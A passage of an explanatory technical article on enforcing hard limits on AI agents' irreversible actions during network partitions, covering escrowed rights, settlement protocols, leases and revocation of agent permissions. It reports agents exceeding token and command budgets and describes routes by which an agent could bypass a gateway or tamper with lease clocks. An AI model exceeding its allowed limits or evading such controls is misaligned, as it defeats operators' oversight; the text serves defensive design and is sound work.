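Dunn and Goodloe argue that the model suits emergency crews, who work with damaged equipment and unreliable radio. Engineers usually want small changes in conditions to cause small changes in behaviour, but many software guarantees lack this property. Under Dunn and Goodloe's rule for firefighting aircraft, for example, position data 31 seconds old is as unacceptable as data an hour old. Limits on error let operators choose how much inaccuracy to allow in each kind of data and adjust it as conditions change.

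They also argue that crews who are close together usually have both the most urgent need to coordinate and the most reliable links. A system could therefore keep tight limits between neighbours and looser ones over long distances. It could also send less detail as the network deteriorates, going from the position of every firefighter to the general location of each team, and finally to only the messages that protect life.

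The argument is plausible, but the memo offers no measurements and presents the model as one possible solution among many. According to the memo, a site has to inform every other site to change a numerical error limit, so crews can't loosen it after the radio fails, though they can still loosen their own limits on order error and staleness. Once a numerical limit is used up, the system starts refusing updates, which is the kind of sudden change that Dunn and Goodloe want to avoid.

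### Compensation

Brewer's main example of a tolerable overshoot is the disconnected cash machine. An account must not fall below zero, and only withdrawals can break that rule, so the machine pays out up to a fixed amount, perhaps $200, and then refuses further withdrawals. When the link returns, the bank adds up the deposits and withdrawals, whose order doesn't affect the final balance. If the account is overdrawn, the bank charges a fee and expects repayment.

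The $200 is an overdraft e_i in the formula above. If each machine applies its limit separately, a customer with an empty account who visits six disconnected machines can take out $1,200. The bank's exposure therefore depends on how many offline machines a customer can reach.

A limit on order error can similarly cap compensation. In an example that Dunn and Goodloe adapt from Yu and Vahdat, two airline servers both sell seat A1, and the airline must then cancel one booking and refund the customer. The airline can set the weight of each provisional booking to the cost of cancelling it. If cancelling costs $300 and the server's order error limit is $3,000, the server can accept ten provisional bookings before it has to confirm some of them with the other servers.

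Yu and Vahdat also calculated how often such conflicts occur. If customers choose seats at random and a server's count of free seats has a relative error of at most γ, at most 1 − 1/(1 + γ) of bookings conflict, and the average is about half that. For γ = 0.25, the maximum is 20% and the average is about 10%. In a test with two servers, 400 seats and 500 attempted bookings, the measured rate always stayed below the calculated maximum.

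Repayment repairs an overshoot only under fairly narrow conditions. A later payment must be able to make up for the loss, someone must be able and obliged to pay, and the harm must not have spread to others before then. A bank overdraft usually meets all three conditions. Repayment for a double-booked seat is less adequate if the passenger misses a funeral. Zhu and Wang point out that compensation is weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. For example, an agent that emails a customer's medical file to the wrong person can apologize but can't undo the disclosure.

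An operator can also deduct an overshoot from the next day's allowance. If the daily limit is 100 changes and the sites make 120 on Monday, Tuesday's limit becomes 80. This works if the limit protects something that recovers over time, such as staff's capacity to inspect changes, but it can't undo permanent harm, such as wiping a disk that held the last copy of some data.

### When an overdraft is only a higher limit

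For irreversible harm, the operator has to choose a total H that must never be exceeded and make sure that the shares and overdrafts together stay within it:

Σ a_i + Σ e_i ≤ H.

Suppose H is 100 and there are four sites. One operator sets a strict cap of 100 and gives each site 25 rights. Another announces a nominal cap of 80 and gives each site 20 rights and an overdraft of 5. In both systems an isolated site admits 25 changes and refuses the 26th, so the guarantee and the stranded allowance are the same. A nominal cap of 100 with an overdraft of 5 at each site is likewise a strict cap of 120 divided into shares of 30.

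Calling the last few units an overdraft can still be useful if it changes how people treat them. For example, the enforcer might admit only urgent repairs on overdraft, alert an engineer each time, or deduct the amount used from the next day's allowance. An operator could attach the same conditions to the last five of 25 ordinary rights.

The two schemes differ if the overdraft is available only during a partition. While the network works, the nominal cap of 80 then stops the four sites at a total of 80 changes. A total of 100 would be safe, but the other 20 are reserved for occasional partitions. With an average demand of 80, the sites would run out and leave work undone on nearly half of all days, compared with 1.3% under a strict cap of 100 with free transfers between sites.

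The guarantee also fails if each site's overdraft resets every time the network partitions. With three partitions in a day and 5 units of overdraft each time, one site can overdraw by 15 units and four sites by 60, so total use can reach 140 under a nominal cap of 80. To keep the total within 100, each enforcer has to count its overdraft across all of the day's partitions.

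## Keeping the count true to what agents did

Shares and overdrafts bound the day's total only if each enforcer's count matches what its agents did. An enforcer records its decisions in its own database, but the effects happen elsewhere, such as at a bank or on another machine. If a message between the enforcer and that other system is lost, the enforcer has to assume an outcome, and a reasonable assumption can let agents exceed the limit even though the enforcer's records show they stayed within it.

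### A refund that comes too early

In Zhu and Wang's example, the allowance is two payments, and sites A and B each hold the right to make one. B uses its right. A sends a payment request to the bank and gets no reply. After a timeout, the program that manages the budget declares A's worker dead and refunds its right, which B then uses for a second payment. But A's request was only delayed, and when it goes through, the total comes to three payments.

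| Event | Rights used, according to the ledger | Rights left | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a request and gets no reply | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The refund of A's right goes to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays again | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A's payment completes | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The ledger's two figures add up to two in every row, but the agents make three payments. A bounded counter cannot record such a refund directly, because its record of used rights can only grow. The budget program would have to enter the refund as a newly created right, and the counter would then correctly enforce a limit of three.

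A longer timeout makes this error rarer but can't rule it out, because message delays have no known bound. Asking the bank whether the payment has happened isn't enough either, because the bank may truthfully answer no while the request is still on its way, then make the payment a second later. A refund is safe only with proof that the request has had no effect and never will.

Many services accept an idempotency key, a label they use to recognise a repeated request. With this key, A can resend its request without paying twice. But B's second payment is a different request with its own key, so the bank accepts both.

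### Dividing a budget does not settle it

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a rule for agents that hand out work to other agents. If a parent agent has a budget b and gives its children budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then

Σ bᵢ ≤ b.

When a child finishes, its unspent budget returns to a pool that other agents can use. In the example above, both the initial shares and the division after the refund follow this rule. The rule limits what agents hold at any moment, but it doesn't cover a payment still in progress when the right to make it passes to another agent.

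Even on a working network, an agent can exceed its share of the budget unless the system reserves the most tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers charge) that each call could use. Ye and Tan's monitor checks usage only between calls, and halts an agent that has used too many tokens. In their test on 50 research topics, three agents shared 100,000 tokens per topic. The budget was always divided correctly, but in one run an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

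Ye and Tan count this run as a success for the monitor, which stopped a runaway agent, but the agent still exceeded its own limit by 16,000 tokens. They suggest reserving 10% to 15% of a budget for surprises, which here would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. If the other agents had used their full shares, the overrun would have exceeded that reserve and pushed the total over budget.

Checks between calls are still useful against loops. Ye and Tan describe a team that received a bill for $47,000 after two of its agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

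### Reserve, send, settle

Zhu and Wang's protocol charges a right before the request leaves and keeps it charged until there is proof of what happened. It has five parts:

1. *Reserve.* The enforcer sets aside enough rights for the highest charge the action could incur. In the same database transaction, it records the action, its recipient and an identifier that no other action has.
2. *Quarantine, then send.* A second transaction marks these rights as uncertain and stores a signed permit for this exact action. Only then does the enforcer send the request to the gateway, which checks the permit before it accepts. If the same request arrives twice, the gateway returns the first outcome and does not act again.
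3. *Settle.* A signed receipt states the actual charge. The enforcer counts that amount as spent and releases the rest. A signed certificate that the action did not happen and never can releases everything. Without one of these documents, the rights stay in quarantine, even if the worker has died or its lease has expired.
4. *Write off.* An administrator may declare quarantined rights permanently lost. If evidence turns up later, it goes into the record, but the rights stay lost.
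5. *Fence before reissuing.* Each batch of rights has a generation number. Before anyone takes over a lost worker's rights, every gateway must start refusing new requests from the old generation. This block is called a *fence*. A request that a gateway accepted before the fence can still complete, so its rights remain charged. Only rights that are provably unused go to the new generation.

Under this protocol, A's right stays in quarantine because the reply is missing. B has no rights left, so it must refuse the second payment. If A's late payment completes, its receipt confirms a total of two payments. If the request never reached the gateway, the gateway can install a fence and certify that it will never accept the request, and the right can then go to B. If nobody can reach the gateway, the right remains unusable, possibly permanently.

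Settlement also handles actions that use less than they reserved. Suppose an action reserves $10 and three calls to a paid service, and the receipt shows $7.30 and one call. The enforcer releases $2.70 and two calls. Receiving the same receipt again changes nothing. If a different receipt for the same action shows $8.20, the enforcer keeps it for investigation without applying it.

The order of these steps matters because the enforcer may crash between any two of them.

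| When the enforcer crashes | What it can establish on restart | What happens to the rights |
|---|---|---|
| Before it reserves | It has sent nothing | They were never set aside |
| After it reserves, before it quarantines | Its own records prove the request never left | It releases them |
| After it quarantines, before it sends | The request may have left | They stay in quarantine until the gateway answers |
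| After it sends, before it settles | The request may have had an effect | They stay in quarantine until the gateway answers |

If the enforcer quarantines the rights and then crashes before sending the request, the rights are stuck and their capacity is wasted. Sending the request first would be dangerous, because a crash before the quarantine could leave a real payment whose rights look merely reserved. A routine clean-up program might then release them.

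### Six places for a right

At any moment, each right is in one of six categories. The table shows how the day's 100 irreversible changes might be distributed.

| Category | Meaning | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Available (A) | A site can use it now | 52 |
| In transit (T) | It has left one site and no other has accepted it | 5 |
| Reserved (R) | An action has claimed it, but the request has not left | 2 |
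| Quarantined (Q) | The request may have left and the outcome is unknown | 3 |
| Committed (C) | A receipt confirms its use | 37 |
| Forfeited (F) | An administrator has written it off | 1 |

Zhu and Wang prove that the categories always add up to the amount issued, B:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B.

A plain counter of confirmed changes would read 37 here and suggest that 63 remain, although the sites can use only 52.

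The proof treats the rights as separate numbered items instead of a balance. At the start, every item is available. Each protocol step moves particular items from one category to exactly one other in a single transaction, and a repeated message moves nothing. By induction, every item is always in exactly one category, so the total never changes. With several resources, such as dollars and calls, the equation holds separately for each.

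The equation describes the enforcers' records. A further result connects the records to the world:

(actual charges of confirmed actions) + (maximum charges of uncertain actions) ≤ C + Q + F ≤ B.

An action is uncertain if its rights are quarantined or forfeited. If each action in the table uses one right, the agents have made at least 37 changes and at most 41. Nobody knows the exact number, but it can't exceed the limit.

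This bound needs four conditions, and Zhu and Wang show with one-unit examples that it fails if any one of them is missing:

- **Exclusive ownership.** Otherwise, two sites can reserve the same right, and each can make a payment with a valid receipt.
- **One effect per reservation.** Otherwise, a single request can cause two payments while the ledger has a record of one.
- **Complete charges.** Otherwise, a receipt can report zero for a payment that cost one unit.
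- **Fences before reissue.** Otherwise, a gateway can accept an old request after its right has gone to someone else.

An operator can't meet all these conditions alone, because some depend on the service that carries out the action. If the service blocks old requests and answers queries about past ones, the full bound holds. If it issues receipts but can't confirm that a request had no effect, every lost reply leaves rights in quarantine, perhaps permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the six categories still add up, but they may not match what the agent did. If a provider can charge more than the reserved amount, no local method can guarantee a hard limit on spending.

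These requirements are demanding, and the operator's software can't make up for a service that doesn't meet them. The operator may have to set hard limits only on systems it controls, such as its own disks, and accept weaker guarantees for payments to outside companies.

### What each component can spend

Zhu and Wang's partition-confinement theorem applies the same accounting to a broken network. Each component's set consists of the rights that its sites hold when the links fail, in any category except transit, plus the rights that those sites have sent elsewhere and that nobody has yet accepted. As long as no site accepts a transfer from another component, a component can never hold more than its set, and the sets of all components together contain at most B rights.

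Suppose the network splits into {A, B} and {C, D} with the figures in the table. A and B can start new changes with their 30 available rights, and C and D with their 22. D has also sent A five rights that have not arrived. These count towards {C, D}, but D can't simply take them back, because A might already have accepted them.

To settle such cases, each transfer has one decision record, which can change only once, from pending to either accepted or cancelled. D may cancel only if it can prove that A will not accept. It usually can't prove this during the partition, so no site can use these five rights until the links return. A bounded counter also deducts a transfer from the sender at once, but this design adds the option to cancel. Cancelling a transfer that A then accepts would give both sites the same rights.

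A site that has lost contact with the other sites can keep settling its actions if it can still reach its gateway. The gateway for A's disks is in the same building, so A can reserve, act and settle all afternoon. Payments go through a distant bank, so if A also loses its link to the bank, it can't make new payments, and the rights for requests it has already sent stay in quarantine.

### Sub-agents and joined branches

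Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a coordinating agent at A holds ten rights. It gives four to a research agent and three to a billing agent, and keeps three. The research agent then passes two of its four to a specialist. An agent that passes on a right keeps no copy of it.

Zhu and Wang prove that a group of sub-agents can never account for more rights than have entered the group, however its members divide the work. The research agent and the specialist together can therefore make at most four changes, including any with an uncertain outcome. The research agent gains no additional rights if it crashes and restarts or receives the same transfer twice.

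Each transfer can also narrow what the rights may be used for, such as payments to one supplier, but can't widen it. Narrow permissions alone don't keep a total within its limit. The coordinator could give two sub-agents the same permission to pay that supplier, no broader than its own, and both could spend the same last dollar.

A different error, double counting, can occur where branches of the work meet. Suppose the billing agent also consults the specialist, and both branches report to a reviewer. Each report lists the specialist's two unused rights. If the reviewer adds the reports together, it will count four unused rights instead of two.

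The protocol prevents this by separating the flow of work from the ownership of rights. The reviewer can read both reports without receiving any rights. Before combining two batches of rights, a single database must check that they share no rights, come from the same original grant, belong to the current generation and are not tied up in unfinished actions. It then replaces both batches with one in a single transaction. A sub-agent waiting for a payment receipt can hand back its idle rights, but not those charged to the payment.

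### How well tested the protocol is

Zhu and Wang explored every state of a small model of settlement, with two rights, two actors and two generations. None of its 16,592 distinct states broke a rule, and a second version in another programming language reached the same number of states. Neither version could test whether the protocol prevents a right from being in two places, because both store exactly one location for each right. Only the written proof supports that claim.

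A separate model of delegation can represent duplicated rights, though it has only four rights and 21 states. It also showed no violation. When Zhu and Wang removed the checks on which batches may be combined, the four rights became eight, so the model can at least detect this kind of error.

They also built a prototype with two processes, one for a site's ledger and one for the gateway, each with its own database. They tested it on ten schedules of crashes, lost replies and late messages, killing a process nine times in all. Two of the schedules, one with an out-of-date request and one with a late completion, did not involve killing a process. A separately written checker found no violations in any schedule. When the researchers added the timeout refund, the checker detected the fault.

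A script generated the events, with no live language model, and nobody has reported a production deployment. The prototype doesn't transfer rights between sites or combine batches, so only the proofs and small models support the features that matter most in a partition. The researchers did not release the code with the preprint, and both are affiliated with a company that develops agent-governance technology.

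### Agents that can see the count

Heng's experiment with a shared budget of 20 command runs used live agents: a planner, an executor and a verifier working on TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of language-model agents. Only enforcement by the surrounding software kept every team within the limit. Ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands, and showing them the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29. When the software enforced the limit, every team ran exactly 20 commands and had between 1 and 32 attempts refused.

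Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also prevented every violation, as expected with escrow. Average task progress was no lower under either form of enforcement than in the ordinary teams.

All the runs used a single model, and four violations in five runs with the count visible are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The enforcement result depends less on the sample, because software that refuses the 21st command prevents a violation whatever the agents try, as long as it counts the right thing.

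In an earlier round of 27 runs, Heng's guard worked as designed but made no difference. It counted entries in an internal ledger, which nobody had meant to limit and which the task already kept within bounds. Meanwhile, the teams issued 22 to 67 shell commands against a limit of 20.

### Routes around the gateway

The protocol covers only effects that pass through the gateway, so it requires that all of them do, which security engineers call *complete mediation*. An agent may bypass the gateway by using its own password, clicking a button on a web page, or calling a permitted tool that calls another tool internally.

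Even at the gateway, different requests can have the same effect. A command typed into a terminal and a call to a storage service may both wipe the same disk. If the gateway classifies only one of them as irreversible, the count will be too low. Zhu and Wang therefore require the gateway to refuse any request whose effect it can't determine.

No accounting scheme can close these routes, so the operator has to keep passwords away from agents and restrict their outgoing connections. The best protection is to make the target system reject any command that lacks the gateway's approval, because then the operator doesn't have to anticipate every route an agent might find.

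The operator can also cause the problem. If two departments each issue a grant of 100 changes for the same disks, both ledgers will balance even though the agents make 200 changes. The proofs apply to each grant separately, so a limit across several grants needs its own division of rights among the issuers.

### Restored and copied records

An enforcer's rights are data, and people routinely restore and copy data. Suppose A holds 25 rights when its machine makes a backup, and uses 20 of them before the disk fails. After staff restore the backup, A's record shows 25 rights again, so the site can make 45 changes in all. Copying A's virtual machine causes the same problem, because both copies start with the same 25 rights and can use 50 between them.

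With a bounded counter, the error can even go unnoticed. If two copies of A each use 25 rights, each records 25 in A's entry. The merge takes the maximum of the two values instead of adding them, so the merged record shows 25 changes when the agents made 50.

Zhu and Wang assume in their proofs that a site never loses saved records. For real deployments, they recommend tying the records to something outside the database that can't go backwards, such as a log with copies elsewhere or a hardware counter. A remote log is out of reach during a partition, but a hardware counter can work at an isolated site. The enforcer raises the counter with each transaction and saves the new value with its records. After someone restores the 9:00 backup, the saved value is lower than the counter, so the enforcer can tell that its records are out of date. A copy on another machine can't use the original's counter.

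Designers of digital cash faced the same problem. A digital coin is data too, and an offline shop can't check whether the customer has already spent a copy elsewhere. One solution is to store the balance on a tamper-resistant chip that deducts each payment and never releases a copy. This prevents double spending until someone breaks into a chip, which lets them spend the same money repeatedly.

Chaum, Fiat and Naor proposed detection instead, in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1988). Each coin contains k pairs of hidden values. The two values in a pair together reveal the customer's identity, but either one alone reveals nothing. At each payment, the shop chooses one value at random from every pair, and the customer has to disclose it. A customer who spends the coin once therefore stays anonymous. If the customer spends it at two shops, the bank can identify them unless both shops chose the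 same value from every pair, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million with 20 pairs. But the bank discovers the fraud only after both shops have handed over their goods and deposited the coin.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro would store offline money on users' devices. An offline payment would be final once the payer's and payee's devices have updated their records, so the design depends on devices that resist copying. The proposal also provides for limits on offline holdings and payments, which can reduce the damage if that protection fails.

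Neither detection nor compensation helps much after a disk has been wiped, so rights to make irreversible changes need to be protected against copying. After a restore, an enforcer without a hardware counter should allow no irreversible changes until it has checked the gateway's own log, or another up-to-date record, to find out how many rights it had already used.

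## Withdrawing permission from an agent that cannot be reached

So far, every right has stayed valid until someone used it, but operators also need to withdraw permission. Suppose the operator learns at 2:00 that an attacker has tampered with the agents at D, and withdraws their permission to wipe disks. D's links have been down since noon. Its enforcer still holds 25 rights and can reach the disks in its own building.

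### Why revocation can't take effect at once

The rule "no action follows a revocation" has already failed the test for invariant confluence. No protocol can enforce it while isolated sites can act, for the same reason that two isolated sites can't both be free to use the last unit of an allowance. At 2:01, D's enforcer has the same information as on a day without a revocation, so if it refuses a change now, it would also refuse that change on such a day. An operator who wants no action after a revocation therefore has to forbid isolated sites to act at all.

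An order to halt everything is also a message, so a partition blocks it too. A wall switch at D still works, but someone has to be there to press it.

The authority could instead treat a revocation as complete only after every enforcer has confirmed it, so that no action could use the revoked permission after that point. But *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that a single offline agent makes this procedure either hang or fail open, which leaves the agent with its permission.

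Some revocations don't need the network. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, a change of model, abnormal patterns of calls and a detected injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads). D's own enforcer may detect abnormal calls and suspend the agent, but it can't receive word of a leak that staff discover at A. In such cases, an operator can at most promise to limit what happens between the revocation order and its effect.

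### Leases

A lease grants permission for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation fetches a program with a ten-second lease. It can run its local copy without contacting the server for ten seconds, after which it has to check with the server and renew the lease. The server delays installing a new version until each leaseholder has agreed or its lease has expired, so an unreachable workstation can delay the change by at most ten seconds. The server grants no new leases on the file while a change is waiting, because renewals could otherwise postpone the change forever.

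For D, the "file" is the record that its agents may wipe disks, and a revocation is a new version of that record. Suppose the lease lasts ten minutes and the authority refuses to renew it from 2:00. D's last renewal can't be later than 2:00, so its permission ends by 2:10 even if no message arrives. In this case D could not renew after noon, so it had to stop by 12:10, and its legitimate work stopped then too.

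An authority can revoke a permission by omitting it from a regular broadcast that renews the others. Gray and Cheriton suggest this method for files that many machines share, where the server omits any file that is about to change. With permissions, the authority needs neither a list of holders nor their replies.

Exclusive permissions require more care. Suppose A controls the water pump under a ten-minute lease, renews it at 1:58 and then loses contact. If the authority gives control to C at 2:00, both sites can operate the pump until 2:08, so the authority has to wait. If it crashes and loses its list of leases, it has to wait for the longest term it might have granted. (Expiry frees the role, but it doesn't justify refunding rights for requests already sent.)

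A later version of the Andrew file system let updates proceed without waiting for clients its server could not reach, so those clients could go on using old data. Clients checked with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. That delay may be tolerable for a document, but not for a pump that two controllers could be operating at once.

### Clock error

The authority and the enforcer time the lease with separate clocks. If the authority's clock runs fast, it may give the pump to C while A's lease is still valid. If A's clock runs slowly, A may continue after its lease has ended. The opposite errors are safe, because A stops early or the authority waits longer than necessary. Gray and Cheriton allow for both message delay and clock error by shortening the term at the holder:

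holder's term = max(0, server's term − d − ε),

where d is the time the lease takes to arrive and ε is the allowance for differences between clocks. A ten-second lease with d = 1 second and ε = 0.5 seconds is good for 8.5 seconds. If the delays exceed the term, the lease is useless to its holder but still obstructs everyone else.

The clocks at an isolated site may drift away from the correct time of day. This does no harm if the lease states a duration and the rate of drift has a known limit. Suppose each clock gains or loses at most a fraction ρ of the elapsed time. A starts its timer when it sends the renewal request, which is before the authority starts its own. If A's clock is slow, A's lease of length TTL ("time to live") can last up to TTL/(1 − ρ) in real time. If the authority's clock is fast, a wait that it measures as W may last only W/(1 + ρ). The wait is long enough if

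W ≥ TTL × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

For a one-hour lease and clocks that drift by at most one part in 10,000, the authority has to wait an extra 0.72 seconds.

Clock drift is therefore a small problem. Tampering is more serious because anyone who can set A's clock back can prolong its lease, so the agents must not be able to alter the timer. An operating system may also pause the enforcer between checking the lease and sending a command. To prevent late commands, the gateway should check the lease at the moment a command takes effect.

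### Heartbeats and automatic shutdown

A heartbeat is a short message that one program sends another at regular intervals. If the authority sends D a heartbeat every minute and D's enforcer shuts its agents down after ten minutes without one, D has a ten-minute lease that each heartbeat renews. As with any other lease, the agents stop within ten minutes of the last renewal, and a long partition shuts them down even if the authority never withdrew permission.

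The heartbeats that renew D's permission must go from the authority to D. Heartbeats from D can show the authority that D has fallen silent, but they can't stop D. If a heartbeat sent to D at 1:55 arrives late, at 2:40, D must not treat it as ten more minutes of permission. One solution is for D to send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a signed reply that contains it.

### Limits on time and limits on actions

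How much harm an agent can do under a ten-minute lease depends on how fast it works. Parakhin proposes a credential that is valid for n actions instead of a period of time. The enforcer counts the actions, and after the nth the agent must obtain a new credential, which the authority refuses if it has revoked the permission. If the agent has used k actions when the authority revokes the permission, it can take at most n − k more. Under a lease, an agent that takes v actions per unit of time can take up to v × TTL more, where TTL is the length of the lease.

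Parakhin compared these methods in a simulation that measures time in "ticks", abstract steps with no fixed length in seconds. In the main scenario, one agent made 100 actions per tick and the authority revoked its permission at the start. Another scenario had ten slower agents, each acting in about half the ticks. The table shows the number of actions after revocation.

| Method | Bound for one agent | One fast agent | Ten slow agents (average) |
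|---|---|---|---|
| Authority notifies agents immediately | v × message delay | 500 | 14.9 |
| Agent checks at intervals | v × (message delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Lease | v × TTL | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Action limit | n | 50 | 32.3 |

The fast agent, acting 100 times per tick, took 100 × 60 = 6,000 actions under a 60-tick lease and 50 under a 50-action limit. These results match the formulas exactly and were identical in all ten runs because nothing in this scenario was random. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not measure any deployed system. The 120-fold difference comes from the chosen settings, since a lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions.

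With slow agents, the action limit did no better than the lease. The agents' 120-tick lease had only 20 ticks left when the authority revoked permission, so the lease performed better than it would in the worst case.

Parakhin estimates the overhead of the action limit at one renewal per 50 actions, or 2%. This understates the delay for a fast agent. At 100 actions per tick, an agent uses up its 50 actions in half a tick, and Parakhin assumes that a renewal takes a full tick. If the agent requests a renewal only after it runs out of actions, it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting.

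None of the scenarios included a partition. Parakhin argues that an isolated agent still can't take more actions than it has left. This follows from the definition if the counter is local and the agent can't reset it. Parakhin leaves to future work the case in which a partition splits the authority into two copies that both issue credentials, and also notes that the limit covers the number of actions and not their effect, so a compromised agent could use its last 50 on the most damaging ones.

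### What an action limit leaves open

Parakhin's theorem covers one credential at a time. If 200 agents each hold a credential for 50 actions, together they can take 10,000 actions after the authority revokes every credential. And unless the credentials expire, an agent that is idle today can use its 50 actions next month.

Combining an action limit with a lease closes the second gap. After revocation, credential i permits at most nᵢ more actions. Its lease also ends within TTLᵢ, during which an agent with a top speed of vᵢ can make at most vᵢ × TTLᵢ. Both limits apply, so the total over all credentials is at most

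Σ min(nᵢ, vᵢ × TTLᵢ).

If 200 agents each have permission for 50 actions, a 30-minute lease and a top speed of one action a minute, they can take at most 200 × 30 = 6,000 actions, because each lease expires before an agent can take all 50. The enforcer has to impose the top speed, because an agent's past average speed doesn't prevent a sudden burst.

The total number of permitted actions still grows with the number of credentials. Even if each of the 200 credentials permits only one action, the total can reach 200, twice the daily limit in the running example. If agents can start sub-agents with fresh credentials, no fixed total holds during a partition. The authority therefore has to cap the number of credentials that still have unused actions. For a total of 100, it could issue two credentials of 50 actions each or a hundred of one. This is the same as dividing the population's allowance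 into rights in advance. A renewal must also replace the old credential, since an agent that keeps both has more than n actions available.

### Tokens that holders can narrow offline

Some access tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let their holders add restrictions without contacting the issuer. An agent at D with a token for all of D's disks could give a sub-agent a version that covers only one rack and expires at 3:00. The sub-agent can add restrictions but can't remove any.

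A gateway can check a restriction written into a token offline if the check needs only the token and the request. A limit on the number of uses also requires a running total, which the token can't carry because the total changes with every use. If an agent gives 20 sub-agents copies of a token marked "at most five uses", no copy records how often the others have been used. A gateway can enforce the limit by keeping its own count for the original token, but two gateways on opposite sides of a partition would each allow five uses, or up to ten in total.

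Parakhin calls these designs "stateless" and recommends combining them with a system that tracks revocation. Narrowing does help with time limits, because a holder can give a sub-agent a shorter lease than its own, and the sub-agent's permission then ends on schedule even if both are cut off.

### Revocation through chains of delegation

If agents pass permission on, someone has to work out who loses it when one link in the chain goes. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as arrows between agents. An agent has authority if at least one chain of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. Write G for the whole graph, reach(G) for the agents that such chains reach, and e for the delegation that someone withdraws. The agents that should stop are

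reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which is everyone who had a valid chain before the withdrawal and has none after it.

Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a specialist, which delegates to a helper. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, the specialist and the helper should continue on the billing agent's authority. A system that stops every agent below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop both. A system that checks only within one organisation can leave a helper running in another organisation after it has lost its only source of authority.

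Liu and colleagues replayed workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for assembling agents. In 320 cases, a shared agent had another valid chain. Their method preserved all 320, while stopping every agent below the link preserved none. The workflows were controlled examples, so the figures don't show how common such sharing is.

A site with signed records of delegations and revocations can do this calculation and check it without asking a central server. It still needs the network to deliver the revocations, and the result is exact only for those it has received. Liu and colleagues' design does not cover delivery or delayed updates. A site can detect an attempt to replace its revocation log with an older version, but it cannot tell whether newer entries exist elsewhere.

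A partition can also separate revocations that stop an agent only when combined. For example, the specialist should stop if the scheduling and billing agents both withdraw permission, but not if only one does. In tests on random graphs, handling such withdrawals one at a time missed at least one agent that should have stopped in about 21% of cases. Suppose the component {A, B} receives only the scheduling agent's withdrawal and {C, D} receives only the billing agent's. The specialist then keeps its authority on both sides, even though no valid chain remains.

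To allow for the delay, Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for v × (TTL + δ) actions, where δ is the time a revocation takes to spread. During a partition δ has no limit, so the budget stays finite only if the office that renews leases also handles revocation. If D had its own server that could renew leases, D's agents could keep renewing indefinitely while isolated.

### Actions already under way

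Even a revocation that reaches the agent may not cover everything the agent has already set up, such as a queued message, a scheduled job or a second credential obtained with the revoked one. In two widely used agent protocols, MCP (for connecting agents to tools) and A2A (for connecting agents to one another), cancellation is a request and does not guarantee that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a stronger goal called *root-scoped quiescence*. A system reaches it when one original grant of permission can no longer cause any new effect through a declared list of services. Their protocol works as follows:

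1. The authority records that the grant has ended and issues no further permissions under it.
2. Every gateway installs a fence against new requests under the old grant.
3. Each gateway accounts for the requests it accepted before its fence, and the services account for every message still travelling between them.
4. An agent that also has permission from an independent source may continue, but only after an explicit switch to that source.
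5. A checker issues a certificate if all the evidence is complete. Otherwise it reports either known unfinished work or an indeterminate result.

The researchers tested this with a worker process that had already scheduled an action. When the controller only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through in both runs. It also went through in the one run where the authority ended the grant but the gateway had no fence. With a fence, the gateway rejected the action in both runs. These runs were part of a set of 17 cases, all of which matched the predictions. The effects were harmless test records on local software, so the tests demonstrate the mechanism but not its performance with outside services.

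Revocation at the authority doesn't bind a gateway until the gateway installs its own fence. The protocol needs a network to carry the order to every gateway and return the evidence. A permanent partition can prevent the certificate from ever being issued, but it can't cause a false one to be issued.

Leases can get around this. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence if the clock is trustworthy, its error has a known limit, and the expiry covers all work derived from the permission. If D's gateway rejects every command after the lease ends, the authority can count D as closed without hearing from it, except for commands the gateway accepted earlier. Some outside services offer no fence, no expiry and no way to query them. No checker can tell from outside whether such a service has a delayed job waiting, so none can certify it.

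### Choosing a lease length

A short lease limits the harm an agent can do after its permission is revoked, but it also stops legitimate work in any partition that outlasts the lease. To choose a lease length, the operator needs to know how fast the agents can act and how many actions after a revocation it can tolerate, and it needs a record of past partitions.

Suppose D's enforcer admits at most one irreversible change every five minutes, D holds 25 rights for the day, and the authority renews the lease every five minutes. In the past year D had ten partitions of 10 minutes, four of an hour and two of six hours. When a partition begins, at most five minutes of the lease have run, so with a 15-minute lease D can work for at least 10 minutes. It could then lose up to 50 minutes in each one-hour partition and 350 minutes in each six-hour one, for a total of 4 × 50 + 2 × 350 = 900 minutes,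 or 15 hours.

| Lease | Most changes at D after a revocation | Most hours of halted work in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 15 |
| 65 minutes | 13 | 10 |
| 6 hours 5 minutes | 25 | 0 |

D is fast enough to make 73 changes during the longest lease, but it runs out of rights after 25. If the operator can tolerate 15 late changes at D, the 65-minute lease is the best of the three. If a single revocation has to cover all four sites and the other three have the same settings as D, the figures in the middle column quadruple to 12, 52 and 100 changes.

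Halted work adds up over the year, so past averages are a reasonable guide. Late changes happen only when a revocation and a partition coincide, but an attacker who controls an agent may cut the link to delay the revocation. The operator should therefore plan for the worst case in the middle column.

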